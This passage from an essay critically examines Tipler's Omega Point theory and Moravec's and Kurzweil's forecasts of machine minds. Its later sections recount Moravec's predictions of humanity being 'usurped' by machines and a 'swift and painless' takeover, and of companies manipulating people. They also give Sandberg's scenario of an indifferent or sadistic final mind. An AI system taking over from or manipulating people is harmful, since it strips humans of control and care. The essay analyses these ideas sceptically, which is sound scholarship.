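| First 30 minutes | 500 | 619 | 693 |
| Next 15 minutes | 250 | 491 | 693 |
| Next 7½ minutes | 125 | 390 | 693 |
| Total before the end | 1,000 | 3,000 | unlimited |

The middle column shows why Dyson gave up on collapsing universes. In his simple model, the temperature of the background radiation rises as shown there, and so would the thinking speed of creatures that kept pace with it. That increase is too slow for endless computation before the collapse, which requires P/T to grow at least as quickly as in the last column. Because the temperature is also rising, the power must rise even faster, and the total energy needed is infinite. Dyson took this as a reason to look elsewhere, while Tipler looked for a way to supply the energy.

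The example also shows that Tipler leaves almost all of the infinite computation to the last moment. Physicists have no tested theory of what happens within about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds of the end of such a collapse, an interval called the Planck time, because quantum effects on gravity should then become important. Starting from one hour, the remaining time halves about 155 times before reaching that limit. By then the computer in the last column has processed only some 107,000 bits, and no tested theory covers the rest of its computation. Tipler told Horgan that almost all the computation will happen when the universe is smaller than the Planck length, and he believes that equations for quantum gravity from the 1960s still hold there.

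### Steering the collapse

Tipler proposed getting the energy from a collapse that is uneven. If a universe shrinks faster along one axis, radiation moving along that axis becomes hotter than the rest, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. If it shrinks equally in every direction, its radiation has the same temperature in every direction and can't power an engine. The best case is a universe that flattens along one axis while keeping its size along the other two. Tipler calculated that the energy available from such a collapse grows without limit.

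A collapse also tends to produce event horizons, boundaries beyond which signals can never reach a given observer. In the simplest collapsing universe, all observers eventually lose touch with one another, however close they are. No mind could survive this, because one side of its brain would lose touch with the other. Tipler described the end of time using a method devised by the British physicist Roger Penrose, in which two histories end at the same point if they can stay in contact until the end. By this definition, a universe with no event horizons ends in a single point, which Tipler called the Omega Point.

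Flattening can remove horizons as well as supply energy. While the universe shrinks along one axis by a factor of about 70, light can travel all the way round it in that direction. The American physicist Charles Misner had pointed out that if a universe flattened along one axis, then a second, then a third, and repeated the series endlessly, light could go round it infinitely often in every direction. Misner proposed this as an account of the universe's beginning, but he dropped the idea when he realised how improbable such a series was. Tipler proposed that living things would bring the series about. He wrote that "mere survival dictates expansion," because future civilisations would have to occupy the whole universe before they could push it from each flattening into the next.

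Tipler never showed in detail how they would steer the collapse. He relied on the collapse being chaotic, so that a small, well-chosen push at one time can make a large difference later. But small errors also grow in a chaotic system. In a letter to the London Review of Books, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath objected that predicting such a system would take infinitely precise information. This overstates the difficulty, since they could correct their mistakes as they went. To correct the shape of a whole universe, however, they would need to combine observations from all of it. In Tipler's simple model, even light that set out from the Big Bang reaches the opposite side only when the expansion stops. They would therefore need good communication across the universe to steer it, but that communication would become possible only after the steering had worked.

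Living bodies and silicon computers would both vaporise long before the end. Only programs would survive, running on some material that nobody knows how to use, and Tipler said the human species would be extinct by then. Humans would share in the outcome only if the final minds resurrected them as simulations, which he expected them to do.

### From "could happen" to "must happen"

The argument so far is that endless computation may be consistent with the laws of physics if the universe collapses and its inhabitants can steer it. Tipler also claimed that this will happen, which required a different kind of argument.

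The equations of physics usually have many solutions, and physicists use boundary conditions to pick out the one that applies. The equation for a vibrating string, for example, allows countless motions, but a guitar string can play only certain notes because its ends are fixed. Cosmologists who apply quantum theory to the whole universe use a wave function, which assigns probabilities to entire histories, and they need a boundary condition to select it. In 1989 Tipler proposed the "Teilhard boundary condition", which selects a wave function for which every classical history, meaning one that follows the familiar laws of physics, ends in an Omega Point. It also requires life to arise in at least one of these histories and continue to the end.

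Tipler could legitimately set his boundary condition at the end of time, since Einstein's equations work equally well in both directions of time. In 1994 he suggested that his wave function could be identified with Teilhard's radial energy, because in both cases the ultimate future guides the present. But stating a boundary condition doesn't show that the universe satisfies it. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking had proposed a different condition for the wave function, and by Tipler's account life dies out in every history their condition allows. He also admitted in 1989 that he could only conjecture that a wave function meeting his condition exists.

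In the 1994 book, Tipler offered two reasons to believe that life will last for ever. One was that theories ending in universal extinction are ugly. He thought physicists have learned to prefer beautiful postulates, so he recommended eternal life "at least as a working hypothesis". In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy suggested that this hypothesis looks beautiful mainly because people want eternal life.

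Tipler presented his other reason as a proof. He argued that a universe exists physically only if it contains observers, so it would cease to exist when its last observer died. Leslie noted that this revives the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley's doctrine that to exist is to be perceived, and that people seem able to describe unperceived things without contradiction. Tipler also said that if the laws of physics would kill the last observers, there is a history in which the laws change at that moment and life goes on. If this were sound, life would survive in any universe, including one that expanded for ever, so the proof gives no reason to expect the particular kind of universe that he predicted.

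### The predictions and the measurements

Tipler wanted astronomers and particle physicists to test his theory, and he made unusually specific predictions. He said the universe must be closed, meaning finite in size and, in his models, certain to stop expanding and collapse. He argued that life in an ever-expanding universe would fail, either because it would lack the energy to signal over growing distances or because matter would spread out too quickly for it to build larger memories.

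In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. If it remains constant, the universe will never collapse, and event horizons will permanently separate its regions. On the mailing list of the transhumanist Extropians, John Clark called the acceleration "very bad news for the theory" (Clark, 2001). Dyson's plan also fails if dark energy is constant, because each region has a finite supply of matter and its temperature never falls below a very low minimum.

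Tipler based his predictions about particles on how life would have to store information as the universe collapsed. Heat would destroy molecules well before the end, so life would have to move its information into waves filling the whole universe. That would take time, so something would have to slow the collapse. Tipler thought the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, could help slow it if the field interacted with the changing shape of space. The effect would be greatest if the Higgs particle were as heavy as the standard theory of particles allows. He concluded that the Higgs particle's mass was 220 ± 20 GeV and the top quark's was 185 ± 20 GeV, where one GeV is roughly the mass of a proton.

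Physicists at Fermilab discovered the top quark in 1995, and its mass is now known to be about 173 GeV. The astronomer Donald York, reviewing the book that year (York, 1995), wondered what his colleagues would make of Tipler's successful prediction. An Extropian post also titled *The Physics of Immortality* pointed out that Tipler had kept his figure despite a report of a much lower one. The prediction was a real success but not a very surprising one. By Tipler's own account, experiments had ruled out masses above 200 GeV and, by September 1992, masses below about 110 GeV. His range covered nearly two-fifths of the masses still possible.

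Tipler's prediction for the mass of the Higgs particle was wrong. In December 2011, when the first signs of the particle were emerging, a blog post titled *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* recalled his figure of 220 GeV (The Big Questions, 2011). The next year, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva announced the particle's discovery at about 125 GeV. The gap between this mass and Tipler's prediction was nearly five times his margin of error.

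He was also wrong about the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion. He said it could be at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light-years). Astronomers still disagree about the value, but their measurements lie between about 67 and 74. Tipler correctly said that the temperature of the cosmic background radiation would vary across the sky by less than 6 parts in 100,000. The variations are about one part in 100,000. But a satellite had already detected them in 1992, and rival theories of the early universe also allowed them.

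### Tipler's replies

Horgan asked Tipler in 2024 how his theory had changed. Tipler replied that he had always known the universe must accelerate at some stage, but had "stupidly" expected this to happen during the contraction. He called this the worst mistake of his life and said he could have predicted the acceleration discovered in 1998. He also said the link he had assumed in 1994 between the Higgs field and gravity was nonsense, which removes the basis for his Higgs prediction.

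Tipler now thinks that life will control the acceleration of the universe's expansion and eventually end it. In his later papers, life does this by destroying ordinary matter in a way that cancels the dark energy. This reconciles the theory with an accelerating universe, but it also means that measuring today's expansion can no longer refute the theory, because our distant descendants could still cause the collapse.

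He also told Horgan that he can now prove the Omega Point from known laws, whereas in 1994 he had only explored what would follow if life survived. His proof starts with the slow evaporation of black holes, which takes about 10⁶⁴ years for one as heavy as the Sun, according to Dyson's table. Tipler holds that complete evaporation would destroy information and violate unitarity, a basic law of quantum mechanics, so the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating. He then argues that event horizons at the end would force the universe's entropy, a measure of its disorder, toward zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so there can be no horizons, and the universe must end in a single point. Tipler concludes that life must survive, since only intelligent life could guide the universe there.

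Many physicists reject the proof's first step, on which the rest depends. They think an evaporating black hole returns its information in the radiation it gives off, in which case unitarity does not require the universe to end before its black holes finish evaporating. Hawking, who first argued that the information is lost, changed his mind in 2004. The last step is also doubtful, because even if the universe had to lose its horizons, it would not follow that living things must remove them.

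Tipler's theory implies that the cosmic background radiation consists mainly of a field other than ordinary light. Tipler said that the investor Peter Thiel had paid for equipment to test this and that the results looked good. Even a clear positive result would not show that the universe will collapse or that anyone will be there to steer it, because the test concerns the early universe.

### Deutsch's defence and the critics

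The British physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, was the theory's most distinguished defender. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he argued that the laws of nature permit a computer that could simulate any physically possible environment. The strongest form of this principle requires unlimited computation, which an Omega Point universe would provide. Deutsch accepted much of Tipler's physics for this reason but rejected most of the theology. He pointed out that beings near the end of time did not create the universe and cannot answer prayers today.

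Deutsch wrote that the theory "deserves to become the prevailing theory of the future of spacetime" until someone refutes it. Tipler quotes the first part of this sentence on his website but omits the condition. The supernova results, which appeared the year after Deutsch's book, removed the grounds for treating the 1994 version as the prevailing theory, but they did not affect his more general question of whether physics limits how much anyone can compute.

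According to Oppy, the South African cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a 1994 review for *Nature*. Ellis had written a standard work on the large-scale structure of space and time with Hawking, and Tipler's technical appendix refers readers to it for some definitions. Ellis's verdict is too sweeping if it includes the calculations about energy and horizons, which address real questions in relativity. It is fairer as a judgment of how Tipler advertised his conclusions. Tipler opens the book by promising bereaved readers that modern physics guarantees a reunion, but some 300 pages later he says that he does not yet believe in the Omega Point, because no experiment has confirmed it.

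Oppy himself objects to the claim that the Omega Point is all-knowing and all-powerful. Tipler reasoned that life's knowledge and control grow without limit as the end approaches, so they must be complete at the end. But the Omega Point is a mathematical boundary of space and time, not a place or moment within them. The computer in the example speeds up without limit as the remaining time shrinks, yet it never reaches infinite speed, because nothing is running once no time remains. Tipler's physics, if it worked, would provide an endless series of increasingly powerful minds, with no final one.

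### Could the universe still collapse?

Whether the universe will collapse depends on how dark energy behaves in the future, which recent observations have made less certain. In March 2025, the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which surveys the sky from a telescope in Arizona, published results from almost 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the cosmic background radiation and supernovae, the results fit better with dark energy that has weakened over the past few billion years than with constant dark energy. The strength of the evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the team used, which is below the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

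Later studies reached different conclusions. In November 2025 researchers from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, recalibrated the supernovae that had given the strongest result, and its significance fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. The same month, a group in South Korea argued that supernovae from younger stars are fainter than astronomers had assumed, and that correcting for this shows the expansion is already slowing down. Other astronomers dispute the correction. In January 2026 the Dark Energy Survey published its combined analysis of all six years of its data, in which a constant dark energy fitted about as well as a changing one.

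Even if dark energy is weakening, it may only be fading toward zero. The universe would then keep expanding, ever more slowly, unless it contained slightly more matter than the critical amount needed to halt the expansion. Tipler's theory requires such an excess. He calculated that the universe must grow to at least 300,000 times its present size before it starts to collapse, to leave room for all the later flattenings, and this implies an excess of only about three parts in a million. Present measurements are several hundred times too coarse to detect that, so they allow this kind of collapse but give no reason to expect it.

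Dark energy might instead turn negative and pull the universe together. In 2025 the physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the new data. In their model the universe expands for about another 11 billion years and ends in a collapse about 20 billion years from now. The turning point comes far too soon for Tipler, who put it about 10¹⁸ years away, and the universe never reaches twice its present size.

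## Tipler's argument that the final intelligence will be kind

Tipler expected the last minds in the universe to bring back everyone who had ever died and give them endless happy lives. His physics, even if it worked, would only give those minds unlimited computing power. He needed a separate argument that they would use some of it for the dead, and he offered a cautious version in 1989 and a bolder one in 1994. In both, he writes about what "the Omega Point" will choose, by which he means the minds that exist shortly before the end, not the end point itself.

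### How the dead could return

If a mind is a program, as Tipler held, a dead person can live again only if someone runs the program again. Tipler's 1989 paper described two ways of doing this. In one, which requires a universe without event horizons, light that left a person's body long ago reaches minds near the end of the universe, who could use it to work out what the person was like. He admitted that he had ignored the matter that blocks and scatters light, so he could not say how much of the past they would recover.

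Alternatively, they could do without records and simulate every possible human being, which would include all the dead. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler estimated the size of this task using the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information fits into a region of a given size and mass. For a human being the limit is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 10⁴⁵ different states. Because that number is finite and memory grows without limit near the end, the simulation would eventually use only a tiny share of the available memory. The philosopher David Hume had joked that a general resurrection would require new universes to hold everyone, including the porter who is drunk on gin by ten o'clock, and Tipler replied that there would be room for the porter.

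Philosophers disputed whether the simulated porter would be the same man. Antony Flew argued that punishing a replica for the original's sins would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other did. Tipler answered that our bodies replace much of their material during life, so a person must be a pattern, and an exact copy has the same pattern. In *Tipler*, a critical notice on the Internet Infidels site, Oppy objected that a computer would contain only a representation of a person, and that representing flesh and blood does not create it.

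Simulating every possible person raises another difficulty. Hans-Dieter Mutschler, who taught philosophy and theology at a Jesuit college in Frankfurt, pointed out in *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology* (1995) that the computer "would compute me even if I had never lived". What people actually did would then not affect who came back. On the Extropians' mailing list, one member called people brought back this way "chimeras", because nobody near the end of the universe could know which of the possible lives had really happened. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist then studying in Stockholm, replied in 1996 by asking what the chimeras would think. Someone who woke in paradise with a full set of memories might not much care if they learned that even the Omega Point could not tell whether they were the original.

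### From "I cannot say" to "will choose"

In 1989 Tipler argued that life must keep learning in order to survive the collapse, and that complete knowledge includes knowledge of the past. Studying a past life closely enough means simulating it, and he held that a sufficiently exact simulation of a living person is alive. So the search for knowledge would seem to bring back the dead. But he wrote that he "cannot say" whether the Omega Point would choose to use its power in this way.

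Even if the search for knowledge brought back the dead, it would not make them happy. An exact simulation of the past would repeat every illness and act of torture, and by Tipler's own reasoning the simulated victims would feel them. He noted that the minds could instead start a simulation at the moment of death, give the person a young body and put them somewhere pleasant, but historical curiosity gives the minds no reason to do that.

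Tipler relied on what he called "grace" to argue that the afterlife would be happy. He accepted that simulated people would have nothing to offer in exchange for immortality and could not force anyone to grant it, but he expected them to receive it because survival near the end would require more and more cooperation, cooperation generally goes with altruism, and looking after the dead would take almost no resources. Since doing good would take hardly more resources than doing evil, he thought we could count on good, "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good". But similar resource requirements give no reason to expect good over evil, and the remark about a good person assumes what he needed to show.

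In 1994 Tipler said he would argue that the Omega Point "will choose" to simulate us. Leslie noted in the London Review of Books that Tipler suggests several motives in his book. The minds might need detailed knowledge of the past to steer the chaotic collapse, simply enjoy having it, or want to compensate us for our present miseries. Only the last motive would be kind, and Tipler turned to game theory and economics to show that the minds would have kind wishes.

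### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Tipler cited the American political scientist Robert Axelrod and two Austrian researchers, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who had studied a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Axelrod used, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

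Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* of another, and that your partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*) points. If you always defect, you get 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Compared with cooperating, defecting earns you 2 more points in the first round but 2 fewer in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if the expected number of later rounds is at least one, which requires *w* to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

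| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect, partner retaliates | Always defect, partner cannot retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 500 |

Tipler had in mind a more forgiving partner, one who defects only if you defected in the previous round. You could exploit such a partner by defecting every other round, so steady cooperation is the best reply only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

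Minds near the end would easily meet either condition. Tipler thought they would be immortal, or would at least expect resurrection, and without horizons each could expect to deal with every other infinitely often. There would also be no last round, in which both players would have a reason to defect. This is a fair argument that minds of roughly equal power would cooperate with one another, provided they could detect and punish betrayal.

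A resurrected human is in the position shown in the last column, where defecting yields more however long the game goes on. Humans could not retaliate against a mind that controlled the computer they ran on, as Tipler conceded when he wrote that they could not enforce their immortality. They would also have little to offer, since a mind that could simulate them could work out anything they might tell it. It would not necessarily be cruel, since it might gain nothing from cruelty, but the benefits of repeated dealings would give it no reason to be kind.

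Tipler tried to cover this case with what he called "cheap" altruism. Following Axelrod, he argued that when kindness requires little sacrifice, the most efficient policy is to be kind to everybody. People with limited time may well find this easier than working out who can harm them, but a mind with almost unlimited computing power could work that out with negligible effort. It might still worry about its reputation if other powerful minds refused to deal with anyone who abused the weak, but they would refuse only if they already cared about the weak. Humans, for example, cooperate closely with one another while keeping billions of hens in cages. Leslie also reported that Tipler expected the minds to fuse eventually into a single person, who would have no reputation among equals to protect.

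Tipler moved from cooperation to love using the economist Gary Becker's definition of altruism. Person A is altruistic toward person B if A values B's welfare for its own sake and becomes happier when B does. Tipler equated this altruism with *agape*, the selfless love that the New Testament attributes to God. But the repeated game shows only that cooperating can benefit a player who cares about nobody else. Mutschler objected that good deeds done for advantage are not moral goodness. The difference would matter to the resurrected, because a player who cooperates for advantage has no reason to continue once the advantage ends.

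Tipler admitted that his argument was "nonrigorous", but he claimed to have proved the converse, that if we do receive immortality, we will owe it to the Omega Point's love. This does not follow either, because the minds might preserve us as a historical archive, which is close to the reason he gave for expecting them to resurrect us.

### Sandberg's doubts

Sandberg thought well of Tipler's attempt to calculate the far future, but he doubted that it would end in universal kindness. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, groups of cooperators can displace defectors, but once nearly everyone cooperates, players who don't retaliate can spread. Defectors can then exploit them and return, and over infinite time this cycle could repeat infinitely often. Nowak and Sigmund reported in 1993 that the level of cooperation in a mixed population could rise and fall indefinitely, sometimes chaotically.

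Sandberg also questioned the argument that the final minds will resurrect everyone because doing so will take almost none of their resources. If resurrection takes so little, a single altruist among many indifferent minds could bring everyone back, which makes Tipler's hope somewhat more plausible, but a single sadist could also bring everyone back and keep them in an endless hell.

Sandberg also saw no reason to expect only one kind of final mind. The universe might end with a benevolent being that resurrects humanity, an elaborate program that aims only to survive, or rivals that go on competing and never merge. Tipler assumed that every intelligence would value immortality and progress most highly, which Sandberg regarded as largely a matter of taste.

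When another Extropian asked for a short explanation of the theory in August 1998, Sandberg divided it into three claims. He called the claim that an Omega Point is physically possible "fairly accepted", and the claim that the universe must have one "a big hypothesis to swallow". He called the claim that the final beings would be nice and resurrect everybody "the weak part". He thought the argument for this last claim "isn't that bad", but said the theory did not need the claim and looked silly because of it. He also said that some people on the list would say nobody can predict anything about superintelligences.

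### Heaven, purgatory and the problem of evil

In the afterlife Tipler described, each person could have a private universe containing ten billion copies of the Earth, and the Omega Point would find everyone an ideal partner. A human brain holds about 10¹⁵ bits, enough for roughly a thousand years of experience, so anyone who wanted to keep growing would have to add memory or merge with a larger mind.

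Tipler did not promise eternal life to every creature. The minds could resurrect flies and cockroaches, but he saw no reason for them to keep these creatures alive forever. He argued that humans are potentially universal computers, able to solve any solvable problem given enough time and memory, while a fly with more memory would only repeat itself for longer. He accepted that chimpanzees might qualify, and he thought pets would return because their owners would want them. His test leaves out how much an animal can enjoy or suffer. A mind as far above us as we are above flies might well set a standard that excludes humans.

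Tipler thought the Omega Point might not resurrect people who were irretrievably evil, and would try to reform other wrongdoers in a kind of purgatory. He treated this reform as a game between the wrongdoer and the Omega Point. The game is finite because human memory is finite, and, as in chess, nothing is hidden. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that in such a game either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Tipler could not say which applied, so he left open the possibility of a hell for people who resist reform forever.

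He was still optimistic because of an economic result called the Rotten Kid Theorem. If a generous parent shares out money according to the whole family's welfare, even a selfish child gains by treating the others well. Tipler suggested that the Omega Point might in this way turn even Hitler's hatred into love, though he thought a Jew murdered at Auschwitz would be justified in never forgiving Hitler. But the theorem assumes a generous parent, so it gives no reason to expect that the Omega Point will be generous.

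Tipler also tried to explain why a good Omega Point allows evil. He accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and argued that every possible history leading to an Omega Point must exist. Some of these histories contain the Holocaust, and not even an all-powerful being could remove it from them, because that is logically impossible. He also argued that endless happiness afterwards would outweigh any finite suffering. But if every such history exists, some may also contain minds that torment the resurrected for a very long time. Tipler could exclude those histories only by showing that cruelty would stop life from reaching the Omega Point, and his argument from cooperation does not show that.

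### Deutsch and the theologians

Deutsch accepted that minds near the end might have the computing power to resurrect the dead, but he did not think this made them God. He argued in *The Fabric of Reality* that they would not even want to be worshipped, because minds that keep learning must criticise their ideas and would oppose religious faith. He suspected that most believers would disagree with Tipler about which features of their religion were essential. Like Tipler, Deutsch inferred something about the minds' values from their intelligence, but his inference was much narrower, since a mind can welcome criticism of its theories without taking any interest in the dead.

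The religion and science journal *Zygon* devoted a symposium to the book in June 1995. York called it a wonderful book with "something to offend everyone". The German Lutheran theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, whose questions to scientists Tipler had set out to answer in 1989, defended him in *Breaking a Taboo* (1995). He thought his fellow theologians should be ashamed that a self-described atheist saw more room for resurrection in modern physics than many of them did. But he held that Christians already have a reason to expect resurrection without Tipler's argument, because the God who created human life will not abandon it to death. Like Teilhard, he started with a loving God, so he did not need Tipler's derivation of love from computing power.

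In *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (1995), Frank Birtel, a mathematician and Tipler's colleague at Tulane, called Tipler's book the best attempt so far to integrate science and religion. He argued that even an implausible model of resurrection has some value if it is consistent, because sceptics can then no longer dismiss the idea as inconceivable. He also conceded that Tipler tried to explain too much with one model and that the book mostly neglects ethics. The second concession is damaging because Tipler promised readers a moral outcome.

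Mutschler replied that September that he found Pannenberg's praise puzzling. He doubted that Tipler could derive grace from a technology, since a technology is a means to an end and grace is a gift. He also asked what would happen if humanity decided not to colonise the cosmos. Tipler can calculate that the Omega Point will come about only if that choice makes no difference. Mutschler feared that such optimism would act as a tranquilliser and distract people from more immediate dangers, such as pollution and the arms race.

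### A promise to persons, not to the species

Tipler's promise did not extend to the human species, whose extinction he called "a logically necessary consequence of eternal progress". One reason he gave was the heat of the collapse. Another was that human brains can store only so much and follow only fairly simple arguments, so the most advanced minds must one day belong to other species. He expected the next stage to be machines, and guessed that computers would match human intelligence within a century. In 1989 he wrote that only a "racist" value system would count the death of the species as an evil beyond the deaths of its members, and in 1994 he changed "racist" to "limited". He valued beings for thinking and feeling, whatever kind of body they had.

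The limits of the brain support less than Tipler claimed. They imply that the most advanced minds will not be human, but less advanced creatures can live alongside more advanced ones, as fish do with us. Only the heat rules out human bodies, and Tipler places it in the immensely distant future. Nothing in his argument requires machines to replace humans before then.

In Tipler's theory, every person who has ever lived may benefit, but only as a simulation and only after the human species has disappeared. Someone who believed this could regard even a catastrophe that killed everyone as an interruption, because the victims would wake up later without noticing the delay. All of this consolation depends on what the final minds choose to do, which makes the weakness of the argument for their kindness more serious.

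Tipler (2012) later went further in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, claiming that science and rationality have a built-in ethical system that will prevent artificial intelligences from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so". Mutschler had already answered a similar suggestion in the 1994 book. He agreed that research would collapse if scientists could not trust one another, but pointed out that needing ethics to work together does not let physicists derive it from physics. Trust among researchers also does not protect anyone else. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis so that they could follow the disease to its end, and they reported their findings to colleagues in medical journals throughout.

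## Moravec and Kurzweil: machine intelligence filling the universe

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected an ending much like Tipler's, with thinking matter throughout the universe, but they based their argument on the falling price of computers. Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kurzweil is an American inventor who began studying trends in technology to time his own products. Neither relied on a loving God or a collapsing universe, so each needed some other reason to expect future minds to treat people well.

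### Machines as humanity's heirs

Moravec made his forecast in the book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an essay adapted from it, he started with the retina, the best-understood major part of the human nervous system. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same work. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so he chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and put the brain at ten trillion instructions per second. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since about 1900, or by half every two years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain soon after 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

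Hardware passed Moravec's figure for computing power earlier than he expected, in the fastest supercomputer by 2002 and in graphics cards for video games by about 2017. He also expected robots to lead the way by learning to see and move before they learned to reason, but today's most capable systems learned mainly from text, and robots lag behind them.

Moravec also argued that machines should count as the next stage of evolution. Humans inherit genes through DNA and culture through example, language, books and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes, but it still depends on human bodies. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can continue without us. In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". This is a serious argument for continuity between biology and technology, but it concerns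 the survival of information. A culture could keep all our science while losing any concern for us.

In a 1995 interview for *Wired* (Platt, "Superhumanism"), Moravec said robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But children do not normally shorten their parents' lives, and in the same interview he predicted that superintelligent machines from space would want the Earth for their own purposes. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

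### Reasons to expect good treatment

Moravec relied on law for the period when people and intelligent robots share the Earth. *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a world around 2050 in which automated companies do all the work. Only humans can vote, and they tax the companies to pay everyone a pension. Designers build corporate law and human rights into the robots' motives, so that a company would rather die than break the law. Law-abiding companies suppress any that break the law anyway, and antitrust rules break up any that grow too large.

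In this scheme, kindness comes from careful engineering, not from evolution. When Platt objected that the scheme seemed unstable, Moravec agreed, and said that crafting these machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever does. Even law-abiding companies worried him a little because, to win customers, they would build detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

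Moravec expected the laws to become ineffective in space. Companies would move dangerous research there, and some would fail and leave their space divisions without an owner. People who wanted to grow beyond human limits would also have to leave Earth and give up their pensions and votes. Moravec called both groups "Exes", for ex-companies and ex-humans, and expected them to keep redesigning themselves. He thought most would stay decent, partly out of habit and partly because immortals with excellent memories would prefer trustworthy partners.

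This argument has the same gap as Tipler's, because humans would have nothing to trade. Moravec came close to admitting this when he wrote that an Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably "be eaten", and that this might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before leaving. He also wrote that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter", which means the principles that spread among the Exes would be those that helped their owners survive.

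Moravec also expected robots to resemble us because we would raise them. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he described intelligent machines as children of our minds that share our goals and are shaped by our values. But he begins the same paper by predicting that robots will slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own". As they do, their upbringing becomes a weaker guarantee that they will share our goals.

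People who did not want to depend on the machines' benevolence could try to become machines themselves by uploading their minds. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time, checks each simulation against the living tissue and then removes the tissue, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. The idea is still current. Laura Spinney, in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026), reports a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

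An individual might survive uploading for a while, but Moravec expected uploaded minds to trade memories and skills so freely that each would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. Competition with artificial minds would also push them to discard their simulated bodies and then their human ways of thinking. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he concluded that the result would no longer be human in any sense.

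### Replaying the dead

Moravec, like Tipler, thought that future minds could bring back the dead. The science writer Ed Regis, quoted in The New Atlantis, explains that Moravec proposed to reconstruct people from whatever traces they had left. For Isaac Newton, these might include a copy of the *Principia* and the faint disturbances his speech left in the air.

Moravec also calculated how much the solar system could store. He allowed 10¹⁸ bits for a person and their immediate surroundings, or 10²⁴ bits for a city of a million people. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, it could hold 10³⁰ such cities. Minds with that much memory could replay all of human history with a tiny fraction of their resources.

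Moravec gave the machines a much weaker motive than Tipler did. He told Platt that they would be interested in us as their past, as scientists are interested in the origin of life. *Pigs in Cyberspace* compares how these minds would see human concerns with how people see the concerns of bacteria, which they do occasionally think about. Such interest need not be kind, since biologists who find bacteria fascinating also kill them by the billion. Moravec did not promise the dead a happy afterlife either. He expected many replays, some accurate and some "artistically enhanced", depending on what the minds wanted.

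Moravec argued that we are almost certainly living in a replay of history, because replays would far outnumber the original. If he was right, the Black Death and two world wars are part of the evidence we have about how the minds running the replays treat the people they recreate.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divided the history of the universe into six epochs. In his account, evolution uses each epoch's ways of processing information to create the next.

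| Epoch | Where the information resides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | Carbon forms complex molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Organisms evolve and develop nervous systems |
| 3. Brains | Patterns in nerve cells | Humans learn to model the world and make tools |
| 4. Technology | Machines and computers | Devices begin to store and evaluate complex information |
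| 5. Merger | Brains combined with machines | The Singularity begins |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | Intelligence spreads out from Earth |

Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. He thought the result would still be human, because to him being human meant belonging to a civilization that extends its own boundaries. But he accepted that the machine part would eventually dominate.

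Kurzweil thought intelligence would fill the universe within a few centuries if it could get around the speed of light, and that otherwise this would take billions of years. He said he would bet on getting around it, but admitted that this was speculation. If nothing can get around the speed of light, intelligence can never fill the whole universe, because the accelerating expansion has already put most visible galaxies out of reach.

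The art writer Chris Wiley argued in *Theologies of Information* (2017) that the six epochs match Teilhard's stages almost exactly, and that Kurzweil's forecast is therefore theology. He pointed out that Kurzweil's book never mentions Teilhard. The resemblance is real but is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who lists atoms, cells, brains and tools in order of appearance will produce a similar sequence. The last two epochs have not happened, so they need separate support. Steinhart, who is sympathetic to both authors, says that the first four epochs justify at most some probability that humanity will reach the last two.

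### The law of accelerating returns

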